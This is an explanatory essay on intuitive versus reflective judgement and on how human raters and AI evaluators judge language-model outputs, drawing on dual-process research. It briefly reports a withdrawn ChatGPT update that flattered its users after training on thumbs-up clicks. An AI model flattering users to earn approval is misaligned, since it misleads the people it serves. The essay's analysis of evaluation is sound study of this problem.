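# Intuitive and Reflective Judgement in the Evaluation of AI Outputs

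## What are intuitive and reflective judgement, and where do people evaluate AI outputs?

Intuitive judgement comes to mind quickly and with little effort. Reflective judgement is slower, because a person holds a question in mind, works through it, and sometimes rejects their first answer. Dual-process theories in psychology treat these as two different kinds of thinking. Over some fifty years, psychologists have applied these theories to logic puzzles, statistics, stereotyping and choices about money.

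The same distinction now appears in discussions of how to judge artificial intelligence. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need evaluators to judge which outputs are good. An evaluator may be a paid rater, a physician, an ordinary user or a second model, and these judgements help shape how developers train models and which ones they release. If evaluators rely on first impressions, training will reward outputs that make a good first impression, whether or not they are true or useful.

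### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration is a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, because the total splits easily into $1.00 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is a plausible price for the ball. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *b* = 0.05. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

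In his Nobel prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the bat-and-ball problem wrong. He attributes the errors to lax checking, since the arithmetic is easy for such students. In his model, an intuitive process produces impressions, and a reflective process monitors and endorses them, often passively, before they become explicit judgements. On this view, even a snap answer involves some reflection, if only to let the answer through.

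We have decent evidence that people think of 10 cents first. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) found that people who answered 5 cents had sometimes crossed out 10 cents in the margin, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. People also do much better on a version with less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. That version has no tempting answer, so people calculate (the bagel costs 12 cents).

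### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of two kinds of thinking is ancient, and Freud had his own version. The modern theory of reasoning began with work by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the 1970s. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes a task used in much of this research. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, and people must pick the cards that could show whether it is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. About 10 percent of people answer correctly. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards named in the rule.

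Wason and Evans noticed that people who had simply matched the cards to the words of the rule still justified their choices by the logic of the task. This suggested that the stated reasons and the choices came from different processes. So when raters explain their ratings in written comments, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that reasoning produced the rating.

Several versions of the theory followed. In *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, Epstein (1994) drew on the study of personality to contrast a rational system with an "emotionally driven" experiential one. Steven Sloman (1996) distinguished associative from rule-based reasoning and proposed that the two run in parallel. In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) criticised this distinction as too loose. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the neutral labels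 System 1 and System 2, which Kahneman made famous.

Evans and Stanovich have since dropped those labels and now prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Face recognition, practised skills and some emotional responses all count as intuitive, and nothing suggests that one system in the brain produces them all. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), opinion in behavioural science has moved away from two distinct systems towards a spectrum. Evans and Stanovich had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that how carefully people reflect varies by degree, but only within Type 2 thinking, which still differs in kind from Type 1. The dispute is unsettled, but it makes little difference to the choice of evaluators because both sides accept that a person can check a first answer thoroughly, carelessly or not at all.

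### Fast, emotional and wrong

Speed, reliance on emotion or analysis, and accuracy are three separate ways to contrast intuition with reflection. Popular accounts tend to combine them, describing intuition as fast, emotional and wrong, and reflection as slow, analytical and right. An argument about evaluators can go wrong if it starts with one contrast and draws a conclusion about another.

According to Evans and Stanovich, an intuitive process runs by itself once triggered and makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Reflective processes do load working memory, and they let a person reason about a supposition without mistaking it for a belief. Intuitive processes are usually faster, but speed doesn't define the difference, since people can also reflect quickly and casually. In three experiments from 1983, Evans and colleagues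 asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 percent accepted this kind of argument. Only 10 percent accepted an equally invalid kind with an unbelievable conclusion. When later studies hurried people or gave them something to remember during the task, logical accuracy fell and belief had more influence, whereas added difficulty alone would be expected to produce more guessing. A quick rating is therefore a reasonable warning sign that an evaluator relied on intuition, though a long time spent on a rating is little evidence of reflection.

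The second contrast, between emotion and analysis, owes much to Epstein, whose experiential system is oriented towards what feels good. An affective reaction is an immediate good or bad feeling about something, such as a reader's irritation at a chatbot's tone, and it is one kind of intuitive response. Kahneman lists it among many impressions that people register automatically, along with size, distance, similarity, surprisingness and fluency (the ease with which something comes to mind or reads). But the bat-and-ball error has no obvious emotional content, and a programmer who sees at a glance that a bracket is missing makes an intuitive judgement with hardly any feeling. Even Epstein does not fully separate feeling from thought, since he holds that emotions nearly always follow from a rapid interpretation of events.

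Evans and Stanovich call the idea that intuition causes all bad thinking perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their theories. Intuition does well where practice has taught people useful cues. Chess masters perceive the board differently from novices, and experienced fire captains usually think of a single course of action and seldom need to compare options. Intuition does badly where cues mislead, and worse in hostile environments, where other people arrange the cues for profit, as advertisers do. Training on ratings could unintentionally create a hostile environment, because features that earn high ratings become more common in the outputs.

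Reflection can also make judgements less accurate. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a study in which language models predicted how people would classify short financial phrases as positive, neutral or negative. Models prompted to respond quickly did better than models prompted to deliberate, apparently because the people had also judged quickly. Whether deliberation helps depends on whether the evaluator is judging facts or predicting other people's reactions.

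### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to measure differences between people, and called the set the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The quick answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The quick answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

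Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. The average score was 1.24 out of 3, and group averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A third of people got nothing right, and 17 percent got everything right. Scores were also related to choices outside the test. When offered a hypothetical $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60 percent of the top scorers chose to wait, compared with 35 percent of those who scored zero. The two groups hardly differed when choosing between a short massage soon and a longer one later. Frederick tentatively suggests that people who think about the money find a strong reason to wait, because the implied interest rate is enormous, while many other choices offer no such decisive reason. If he is right, reflective evaluators have an advantage mainly when an output contains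 something they can find by thinking it through, such as a wrong figure or a step that does not follow.

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. Its items require arithmetic, and *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16*, a paper on an intelligence test, cites scholars who regard the score as a measure of intelligence. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* cites evidence that the test captures something independent of intelligence. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd discusses 59 further studies that Andrew Meyer and Frederick published in 2023. Meyer and Frederick think the bat and ball problem tests more than mathematical ability. Byrd is less sure that it separates reflection from mathematical ability in practice. In his own research, mathematical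 reflection tests correlated with moral decisions much as an ordinary mathematics test did, and logical reflection tests did not.

People can answer correctly without reflecting. When Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud, roughly 20 to 80 percent of correct responses involved no visible reflection, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. That problem has appeared in bestsellers and newspapers, so a person can also get it right by remembering the answer, "5 cents". A low score may therefore be more informative than a high one when choosing evaluators.

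### Where people and models judge AI outputs

The most consequential ratings are probably those that enter training. In a pairwise comparison an evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a numerical score *r*. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

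Two outputs with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the probability to about 73 percent. The developers adjust the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The formula uses only the choice, so an evaluator who preferred A because it was correct raises its score by the same amount as one who preferred A because it looked thorough.

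Public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank finished models. On Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, visitors type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. Nobody trains these voters or checks their reasons. Users of commercial chatbots make an even less demanding judgement when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually with no second answer to compare. Training a model on these clicks can do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter its users, and named a new training signal based on these clicks as one likely cause.

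Expert grading requires more reflection. A rubric, a written list of criteria, directs the evaluator to particular points, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient to seek urgent care. The people who write a rubric don't always apply it. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks the answers against them.

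A language model used to evaluate outputs is an AI evaluator. Sources differ on which models they compare to intuitive judgement and which to reflective judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) classes reward models as "System 1" because they typically return a score directly, and calls language models that write text word by word "System 2 machines". The Behavioural Insights Team puts ordinary language models on the System 1 side and compares only models trained to reason at length with System 2. Both analogies are useful for describing whether a model works through an output before scoring it, but neither label shows that the score is sound.

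None of the leading laboratories appears to publish how it divides this work between people and models, so the division in 2026 is hard to establish. Earlier work shows a division by task. In Anthropic's 2022 work on constitutional AI, people compared outputs for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness using a list of written principles. In HealthBench, by contrast, human experts set the standard and a model applies it. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code, without needing an evaluator. Human judgement is therefore most vulnerable to error on open-ended outputs, where people easily form first impressions that are difficult to test.

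### The argument for reflective evaluators

A common argument draws on all this to say who should do the judging. It has three premises:

1. Quick ratings follow feeling.
2. Reflection corrects them.
3. Some people reflect more reliably than others.

The conclusion is that evaluators should be people who reflect, and a developer might select them with something like the Cognitive Reflection Test.

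Each premise is stronger than it looks. Premise 1 equates intuitive judgement with affective reaction, but an evaluator may respond just as quickly to length, familiarity, an obvious mistake, or which answer came first (an order effect). Premise 2 requires an evaluator to notice that something is wrong and then find a better verdict. The associative-propositional model, which distinguishes having a feeling from checking whether statements are true, is one account of how this might happen. Premise 3 holds only if reflection is a fairly stable habit that carries over from three short puzzles to reading a long answer about someone's medication.

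## How does a first impression become a considered verdict?

The social psychologists Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen introduced the associative-propositional evaluation model in 2006 to explain why people's immediate reactions to something can differ from their stated opinions of it. Most of the research behind the model concerns attitudes to people, social groups and products, so applying it to AI outputs is an extrapolation.

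Suppose someone with back pain asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take, and an evaluator has to rate the answer. The answer is friendly, clear and well organised, but the dose is wrong. It allows two 500 mg tablets every four hours, up to 12 a day, or 6 grams. The usual daily limit for an adult is 8 tablets, or 4 grams.

### From a reaction to a verdict

*Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) starts with associations, the links in memory between things a person has encountered together. Reading the paracetamol answer activates memories of whatever it resembles, perhaps a hospital leaflet or a patient pharmacist. Activation then spreads to linked ideas such as competence and care. It spreads even along links the evaluator would reject after a moment's thought, such as a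 link between neat headings and correct doses.

Because those ideas are pleasant, the evaluator has a favourable feeling. A feeling cannot be true or false, but the evaluator can base a statement on it that can be, such as "I like this" or "this is a good answer".

The next step is propositional evaluation, which Gawronski and Bodenhausen call propositional validation. The evaluator accepts the statement "this is a good answer" by default, and reconsiders it only if it conflicts with other beliefs they have in mind. These may be factual beliefs (12 tablets is too many) or opinions about other things (a similar answer yesterday was poor). If nothing conflicts, the statement can become the verdict.

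Much therefore depends on what the evaluator remembers. Someone who never learned the limit cannot use it to correct a good first impression, however long they think. Someone who remembers the limit as 4 grams must multiply 12 by 500 mg to notice the conflict. Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect inferences that combine several pieces of information to take more mental effort, and distraction may disrupt them. A pharmacist who has told customers "no more than eight" for years may notice the error at once.

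The model's two processes do not match intuitive and reflective judgement exactly, as the pharmacist's quick catch shows. In *Operating principles versus operating conditions* (2009), Gawronski and Bodenhausen distinguish how a process works from whether it runs automatically or under control. People can check a statement against their other beliefs quickly and without planning to, and they can build associations on purpose, as students do when they repeat pairs of foreign words.

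Suppose the evaluator notices the dose. They now hold three beliefs that cannot all be true: this is a good answer, this answer recommends a dangerous dose, and good answers do not recommend dangerous doses. The conflict alone does not show which to reject. The evaluator may drop the first and mark the answer down. They may also decide that the official limit must have changed, or that one slip hardly matters in such a helpful answer. Or they may check the packet. Gawronski and Bodenhausen accept that consistent beliefs can still be false, so an evaluator can resolve the conflict through reflection and still approve the answer. This does not settle whether reflection usually makes judgements more accurate.

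Reasoning can also change the feeling it started from. People who want to believe something tend to search their memories selectively for support. An evaluator who wants to approve the answer might recall that doctors sometimes prescribe unusual doses, and such memories could make the evaluator feel even more favourable towards it.

### Why a rejected reaction can persist

Gawronski and Bodenhausen also use a painkiller as their example. Most people know that aspirin relieves headaches, which is a reason to like it. But they have also often come across "aspirin" and "headache" together, and according to the model this alone can link the two ideas. Because headaches are unpleasant, the sight of aspirin may evoke a slightly negative reaction even in someone who is glad to have it. Thinking "aspirin relieves headaches" does not break the link, and may even strengthen it, because it brings both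 ideas to mind together.

The model allows for both kinds of knowledge because it treats memory as a single layered network. A lower layer contains the ideas of aspirin and headaches, which can be directly linked. A higher layer records that aspirin relieves headaches. A spontaneous reaction can be based on the direct link, while a considered opinion is based on the recorded relation.

Rejecting a thought can leave the association behind it in place. Someone may find that "old people are bad drivers" comes to mind, decide that it is false, and sincerely say so, but still associate old people with bad driving. Denying the thought sometimes makes the association more active. Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect affirming an alternative, such as "old people are good drivers", to work better because it creates or activates a different association.

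If this holds for AI outputs, an evaluator who decides "this is not a good answer" may correct the rating but still associate polish with quality. The next polished answer will then make the same good impression, which the evaluator will have to reject again. Stating what is wrong, as in "this answer could damage someone's liver", should do more to change the reaction, because it connects the answer with something unpleasant.

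How the association formed also matters. If the evaluator likes a style because it resembles one trusted medical website, learning that the website is unreliable should spoil the style's appeal. But if the evaluator has met the style alongside many different good things, it may have become linked to the good feeling itself, and discrediting any one of those sources should make little difference.

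### An experiment with medicines

In 2017, Hu, Gawronski and Balas tested the idea of a persistent link in experiments that Gawronski and Bodenhausen describe. The researchers showed people pictures of pharmaceutical products, each paired with a picture of a good or bad health condition, and told them whether the products caused or prevented those conditions. They then asked for people's opinions of the products and used a priming task to measure spontaneous reactions.

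In a priming task, something flashes up just before a pleasant or unpleasant word, which the person must quickly classify. People classify pleasant words faster after seeing something they like, so their response times indicate a reaction they weren't asked to report. In two of the experiments, response times and stated opinions diverged for products that prevented a condition. With healthy skin and eczema as the conditions, the pattern was as follows.

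| What the product does | Stated opinion | Spontaneous reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Causes healthy skin | More favourable | More favourable |
| Prevents healthy skin | Less favourable | More favourable |
| Causes eczema | Less favourable | Less favourable |
| Prevents eczema | More favourable | Less favourable |

Judging by what the products did, people said they preferred one that prevented eczema to one that prevented healthy skin. Their spontaneous reactions followed the pictures beside the products instead, and were less favourable to the one that prevented eczema.

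In a third experiment, however, people learned what a product did as they saw the pictures, and their spontaneous reactions also followed its real effect. The divergence appeared when people had learned about causing and preventing separately beforehand and had to combine the two memories.

Peters and Gawronski found something similar in 2011 with descriptions of people. Participants read mostly positive or mostly negative statements about four individuals, guessed whether each statement was true, and then learned the answer. Most of the statements about two of the individuals were false. Both spontaneous reactions and opinions followed the true statements, although the model predicted that spontaneous reactions would follow the majority. The corrections affected spontaneous reactions less than opinions only when the researchers delayed them.

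Gawronski and Bodenhausen call the evidence mixed, and these results suggest that timing explains part of the disagreement. An evaluator who sees the correct dose limit next to the dose in the answer might form a bad impression from the start. If the evaluator learns of the error an hour later, they might lower the rating but still like the answer.

Telling people to resist an influence seems to have a limited effect. In a 2014 experiment, Gawronski, Balas and Creighton instructed participants not to let pairings of this kind affect them. The instruction reduced the pairings' influence on the opinions participants reported, but not on their responses in a priming task. An instruction to ignore style might likewise change evaluators' ratings more than their reactions.

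### Feeling as a shortcut

In the associative-propositional model, a feeling suggests a verdict that a person can check. People who use the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut, consult such feelings instead of weighing advantages and disadvantages. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) note how quickly a word such as "treasure" evokes a feeling.

The main evidence comes from judgements of risk and benefit. Societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the risky activities that remain usually have some benefit. Yet people tend to judge beneficial things as safe and risky things as useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had only 5.2 seconds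 for each rating.

For most items, the students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. Unlimited time weakened this tendency but did not remove it. The average correlation was −0.37 among students under time pressure and −0.12 among those without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The difference between the groups was smaller when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student, leaving out two extreme items. These correlations averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

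In a second study, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Telling people that its benefits were high, for example, made them judge its risks as lower. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this work in two larger studies and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits across three technologies. This time, however, telling people that the benefits were low did not change their view of the risks. The results fit an explanation based on feeling but do not prove it, since people might also reason that something so useful is probably safe.

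An evaluator who likes the paracetamol answer might likewise score it highly for accuracy and safety as well as clarity, because all the scores come from one general impression. In that case, asking for separate ratings would not produce independent judgements. A better safeguard would be to require a step that evaluators cannot complete from a general impression, such as writing down the total daily dose.

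In Epstein's experiential system, feeling also acts as a motive. When something emotionally significant happens, this system automatically searches memory for related events and the feelings that went with them. Pleasant feelings then encourage thoughts and actions that people expect to bring more pleasant feelings. So an evaluator might avoid the multiplication partly because finding an error would spoil a good impression. Epstein attributes feeling and analysis to separate systems, whereas Gawronski and Bodenhausen describe two processes that draw on one network of memories.

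### Reasons that come afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) is more sceptical about reflection. In his social intuitionist model, people usually reach moral judgements through quick, automatic evaluations and construct their reasons afterwards. In one of his examples, a brother and sister secretly commit incest once, harming no one. Most people condemn it strongly but struggle to explain why. Critics think that researchers have misinterpreted what participants say in such studies, and that moral reasoning does more to correct biased intuitions than Haidt allows.

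On Haidt's account, the evaluator approves of the paracetamol answer first and then writes that it is "clear, thorough and reassuring", much as people in the four-card task chose cards by matching and then gave logical reasons for their choices. Asking for written reasons would do little to prevent a mistaken verdict, because the evaluator would be looking for reasons to support the one they had already reached. Asking for the strongest reason to reject the answer might work better, since it would direct their attention to the dose.

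Haidt puts less weight on private reasoning than on social influence. If he is right, a colleague who asks "isn't 12 tablets too many?" may do more to change an evaluator's mind than another five minutes of thinking alone. Gawronski and Bodenhausen are more optimistic that evaluators can overturn a reaction on their own, once a conflicting belief comes to mind. Haidt's theory concerns moral judgements, which people often cannot settle by looking something up. The limit for paracetamol is printed on the packet, so his pessimism probably applies less to judging a dose than to judging whether an answer's tone is respectful.

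### Defaults and interventions

Evans and Stanovich take a position between these views, which they call default-interventionist. A quick intuitive process supplies a default response, and slower reflection may or may not intervene. The evaluator's default is a high rating for the paracetamol answer, which stands unless the evaluator stops to examine it. Even then, the evaluator may end up justifying the rating instead of correcting it.

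Evans and Stanovich call Sloman's theory parallel-competitive, because in it intuition and reasoning each produce a result and the person has to resolve any conflict. On that theory, an evaluator would check the dose while enjoying the prose, and might feel torn. Evans and Stanovich think the two kinds of thinking can conflict without a person holding two contradictory beliefs at once. On their account, a careless evaluator can be entirely comfortable with a wrong rating, so asking evaluators how confident they feel would miss many errors.

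In both the associative-propositional model and the default-interventionist account, people accept a first response unless something prompts them to reconsider. But Evans and Stanovich distinguish processes mainly by whether they need working memory, while Gawronski and Bodenhausen distinguish them mainly by whether they take account of truth. The pharmacist who instantly sees that 12 tablets is too many is probably making an intuitive judgement by Evans and Stanovich's definition, but is evaluating a proposition by Gawronski and Bodenhausen's. An evaluator can therefore check facts quickly if they have learned the relevant ones well enough.

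### Are associations and propositions different in kind?

Several psychologists doubt that the model needs two processes. In *Are Associative and Propositional Processes Qualitatively Distinct?*, Kruglanski and Dechesne (2006) examined the claims that propositions can be true or false but associations cannot, and that activating a pattern in memory differs from following an argument. They concluded that the same underlying process may produce both spontaneous and stated attitudes, despite their surface differences.

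Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch's *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, another comment published that year, suggested that a proposition is simply an association whose order matters. "Aspirin relieves headaches" makes sense, but "headaches relieve aspirin" does not, even though it contains the same ideas. A plain association between aspirin and headaches is the same in either direction.

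This could explain why distraction interferes with reasoning more than with simple associations. Similarly, people find it harder to repeat a string of digits in order than to recall them in any order, and explaining this doesn't require two kinds of memory process. Albarracín and colleagues also argue that belief is usually implicit. People seldom label a thought as true, and researchers could measure how strongly someone associates "God" with "true" just as they measure other associations.

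They also point out that different tests of spontaneous reactions often agree poorly, so experimental results from a priming task may not hold for another measure. They cite the sleeper effect, in which people forget that a message was unreliable but remember which side it favoured. An evaluator might likewise remember the paracetamol answer as helpful after forgetting why they rejected it.

Jan De Houwer goes further and questions whether plain associations influence liking at all. His *Propositional models of evaluative conditioning* (2018) sets out the assumption that pairing two things changes how much people like them only through propositions about how the things are related. *Attitudes beyond associations* (De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran, 2020) applies this to spontaneous reactions as well. Someone might notice that a product keeps appearing with pictures of eczema, infer that things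 that appear together are probably alike, and so dislike the product. The proposition can later come back to mind automatically, even if the person no longer believes it. A rejected impression could therefore persist without any plain association.

Gawronski and Bodenhausen reply that much of this dispute is about words. They agree that people store relations such as "relieves", and they think a layered network of associations can hold them. In their view, the real question is whether seeing two things together creates a direct link regardless of how they are related or whether the person believes the information. Experiments in which verbal information alone changes spontaneous reactions do not settle this, because they do not rule out other ways of changing those reactions.

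Their best evidence is a 2009 study by Langer and colleagues. Participants first learned good or bad things about some people, and then learned which strangers those people liked and disliked. Half of the participants then received information that made the good people seem bad and the bad people seem good, while the other half received neutral information. Everyone then rated the strangers. The neutral group took the relationships into account, and preferred strangers disliked by a bad person to strangers disliked by a good person. Reasoning about the relationships should have led the other group either to reverse this pattern or to keep it. Instead, that group preferred strangers connected with someone who now seemed good, whether that person liked or disliked them, which a direct link between the two faces would explain.

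Gawronski and Bodenhausen concede that this result does not fit their own model neatly either. They also accept that their explanation of the mixed findings, in which people sometimes fail to combine separate memories, works equally well without a special associative process. De Houwer and colleagues reply that the argument about networks rests on confusing the structure that stores information with the information itself. Even if associations could store "John loves Mary", the stored information would still be a proposition, because it specifies who loves whom and can be true or false. They add that no existing network model can reproduce how flexibly people reason about relations.

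The disagreement affects how a developer might train evaluators. In a second set of experiments from 2017, Hu, Gawronski and Balas paired neutral things with pleasant or unpleasant ones. They then showed some participants the opposite pairings and only told others to expect them. Both methods reversed participants' stated opinions, but only seeing the new pairings reversed their spontaneous reactions. If this carries over to AI outputs, a warning that polished medical answers can contain wrong doses would help evaluators who have time to apply it. Evaluators who must rate quickly would need practice on many polished answers, with the errors pointed out as they read.

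## Does reflection correct a mistaken first impression?

The argument for reflective evaluators depends on the assumption that people often start with the wrong verdict and reach a better one by thinking it over. To test this, researchers have to record the first verdict as well as the last, because a final rating does not show whether the evaluator changed their mind. Someone who rejects the paracetamol answer may have liked it first and then noticed the dose, or may have distrusted it from the start.

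### Asking for two answers

In the two-response method, people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and think for as long as they like before giving a final answer. The method works only if people do not reflect before the first answer, and some may reflect even when told not to. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) tried to prevent this in four experiments with 419 people in total.

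In one experiment, people were told only to answer quickly. In another, they had three seconds, because a separate group had taken almost that long just to read the problems and click on an answer. In a third, people gave their first answer while remembering a pattern of four dots, which occupied the working memory that reflection needs. The last experiment combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer as well as their first.

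In the critical problems, a tempting answer conflicted with the correct one. Some concerned numbers, such as whether a strong person picked at random from a study of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. "Strong" suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer, so "boxer" is the better answer only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. Other problems concerned logic, such as the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers, where the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

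Averaged over the four experiments, people answered the critical problems as follows.

| First answer | Final answer | Number problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

Of the correct final answers, 75 percent on the number problems and 88 percent on the logic problems had been correct from the start. The deadline and the dots did not reliably reduce these shares. People corrected only about 15 percent of their wrong first answers on the number problems and 11 percent on the logic problems. They also abandoned some correct answers, so the second attempt raised accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on the number problems and 2 on the logic problems.

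Each problem had two possible answers, so some right first answers may have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys also included problems in which the tempting answer was correct, which allow a rough check. First answers to these were wrong 8 percent of the time for numbers and 23 percent for logic. If people had only guessed or chosen the tempting answer, they would have been right at those same rates, 8 and 23 percent, on the critical problems, where the tempting answer was wrong. They were actually right 33 and 46 percent of the time. Guessing might therefore explain up to a quarter of the right first answers for numbers and up to half for logic. However, Bago and De Neys point out that people tended to respond the same way from one problem to the next, which random guessers would not do.

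People who gave the same answer twice were very confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in their first one and spent longer on the second attempt. An evaluator's confidence may therefore indicate whether they would change a rating on a second look, but it is a much weaker indicator of whether the rating is correct.

Correction seems to matter more on the bat-and-ball problem. In a pilot study reported in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) asked 88 people for a quick answer and then a considered one. Only 8 were right at first, but 28 were right at the end, so at least 20 had corrected themselves. This fits Frederick's observation that some people cross out 10 cents before writing 5, although Bago and De Neys note that he does not say how often this happened. The difference may be that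 the bat-and-ball problem needs a calculation, whereas the engineers-and-boxers problem needs only a sense of proportion. Multiplying 12 tablets by 500 mg is more like the bat-and-ball problem, so an evaluator who does not already know the tablet limit has more to gain from a second look.

### Who gets it right the first time?

People who do well on tests of cognitive capacity also tend to do well on reasoning problems. The usual explanation is that they are better at overruling bad intuitions. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, tested this in two studies that used the two-response method with time pressure and a memory task. Cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. Capacity can therefore account for about 19 percent of the variation in correct first answers and 5 percent of the variation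 in corrections (the squares of the correlations).

This weakens the case for calling high scorers on such tests "reflective", but not for hiring them, since a developer who wants accurate ratings may not care whether an evaluator's first or second thought was the accurate one. The difference matters more when the developer tries to improve its current evaluators. If able people succeed mainly because their intuitions are better, giving everyone else more time will not close the gap. In a related point about the Cognitive Reflection Test, Lawson and colleagues note that education or temperament might make some people both more reflective and better informed, in which case their reflectiveness would not be the cause of their right answers.

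### What makes people stop and think?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses results like these to challenge what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that when intuition and reflection conflict, each produces its own kind of answer and intuition cannot produce the reflective one. He finds little support for it in studies of logic, moral dilemmas or sharing money. For example, in two-response studies, people whose final response is to sacrifice one person to save five have usually given the same first response, although psychologists have often treated that decision as a product of reflection.

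People who get a problem wrong often seem to have some sense of the right answer. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and can draw from a tray with 1 red marble among 10 or a tray with 9 among 100. The small tray gives you a 10 percent chance and the large one 9 percent, yet many people choose the large tray because it holds more red marbles. People who make this kind of mistake tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a similar problem where the intuitive answer is correct, such as one with 11 red marbles in the large tray. The effect appears even under time pressure and memory load, though some studies have not found it.

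De Neys concedes that none of this can conclusively disprove exclusivity. No theory defines how many seconds of thought count as reflection, so a defender can always claim that people reflected briefly before their first answer.

He therefore also argues against the common view that a reflective process monitors intuition and intervenes when the two disagree. They cannot disagree until reflection has produced an answer, so reflection would have to be under way before anything had triggered it. Adding a third process to compare the two answers leaves the same problem. If both processes ran all the time, nothing would need to trigger reflection, but people would waste effort on questions they could answer instantly.

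De Neys's solution is that the conflict arises between two intuitions. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

The closer the two intuitions are in strength, the greater the uncertainty *U*, and the person starts to reflect once *U* passes a threshold. In an example with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.6, three people evaluate the paracetamol answer.

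| Evaluator | "Good answer" | "Wrong dose" | *U* | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the limit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Approves without reflecting |
| Half remembers the limit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Stops to reflect |
| Pharmacist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Rejects without reflecting |

On this account, the people who most need to reflect may feel no need to. An evaluator who never learned the limit, for example, feels no more doubt than the pharmacist does.

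Reflection then changes the strengths, and it stops when *U* falls below the threshold again. The evaluator who half remembers the limit might work out that 12 tablets contain 6 grams, which would strengthen "wrong dose" and weaken "good answer", or they might decide that the limit must have changed. Either conclusion could end reflection. If the second cut "wrong dose" to 0.1, *U* would fall to 0.3 and the evaluator would stop thinking, satisfied with a dangerous answer.

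De Neys offers the formula as a first sketch. It gives a *U* of 1 both for two weak intuitions of 0.1 and for two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests that multiplying *U* by both strengths might be more realistic, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. Nobody has yet established which version describes people better.

### Right for the wrong reason

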